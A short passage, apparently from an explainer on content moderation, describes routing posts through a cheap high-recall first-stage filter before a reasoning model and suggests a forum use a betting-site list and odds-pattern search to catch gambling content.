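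Operators can also combine the options. OpenAI uses small classifiers with high recall to pick out content in a risky field, and sends only that to the reasoning model. The forum could copy this design, but an off-the-shelf harm classifier would be a poor first stage because it would send on all the insults, which the policy allows, and miss the betting odds. A list of betting sites and a search for number patterns like "7 to 2" would work better, and the administrators could write both in an afternoon.
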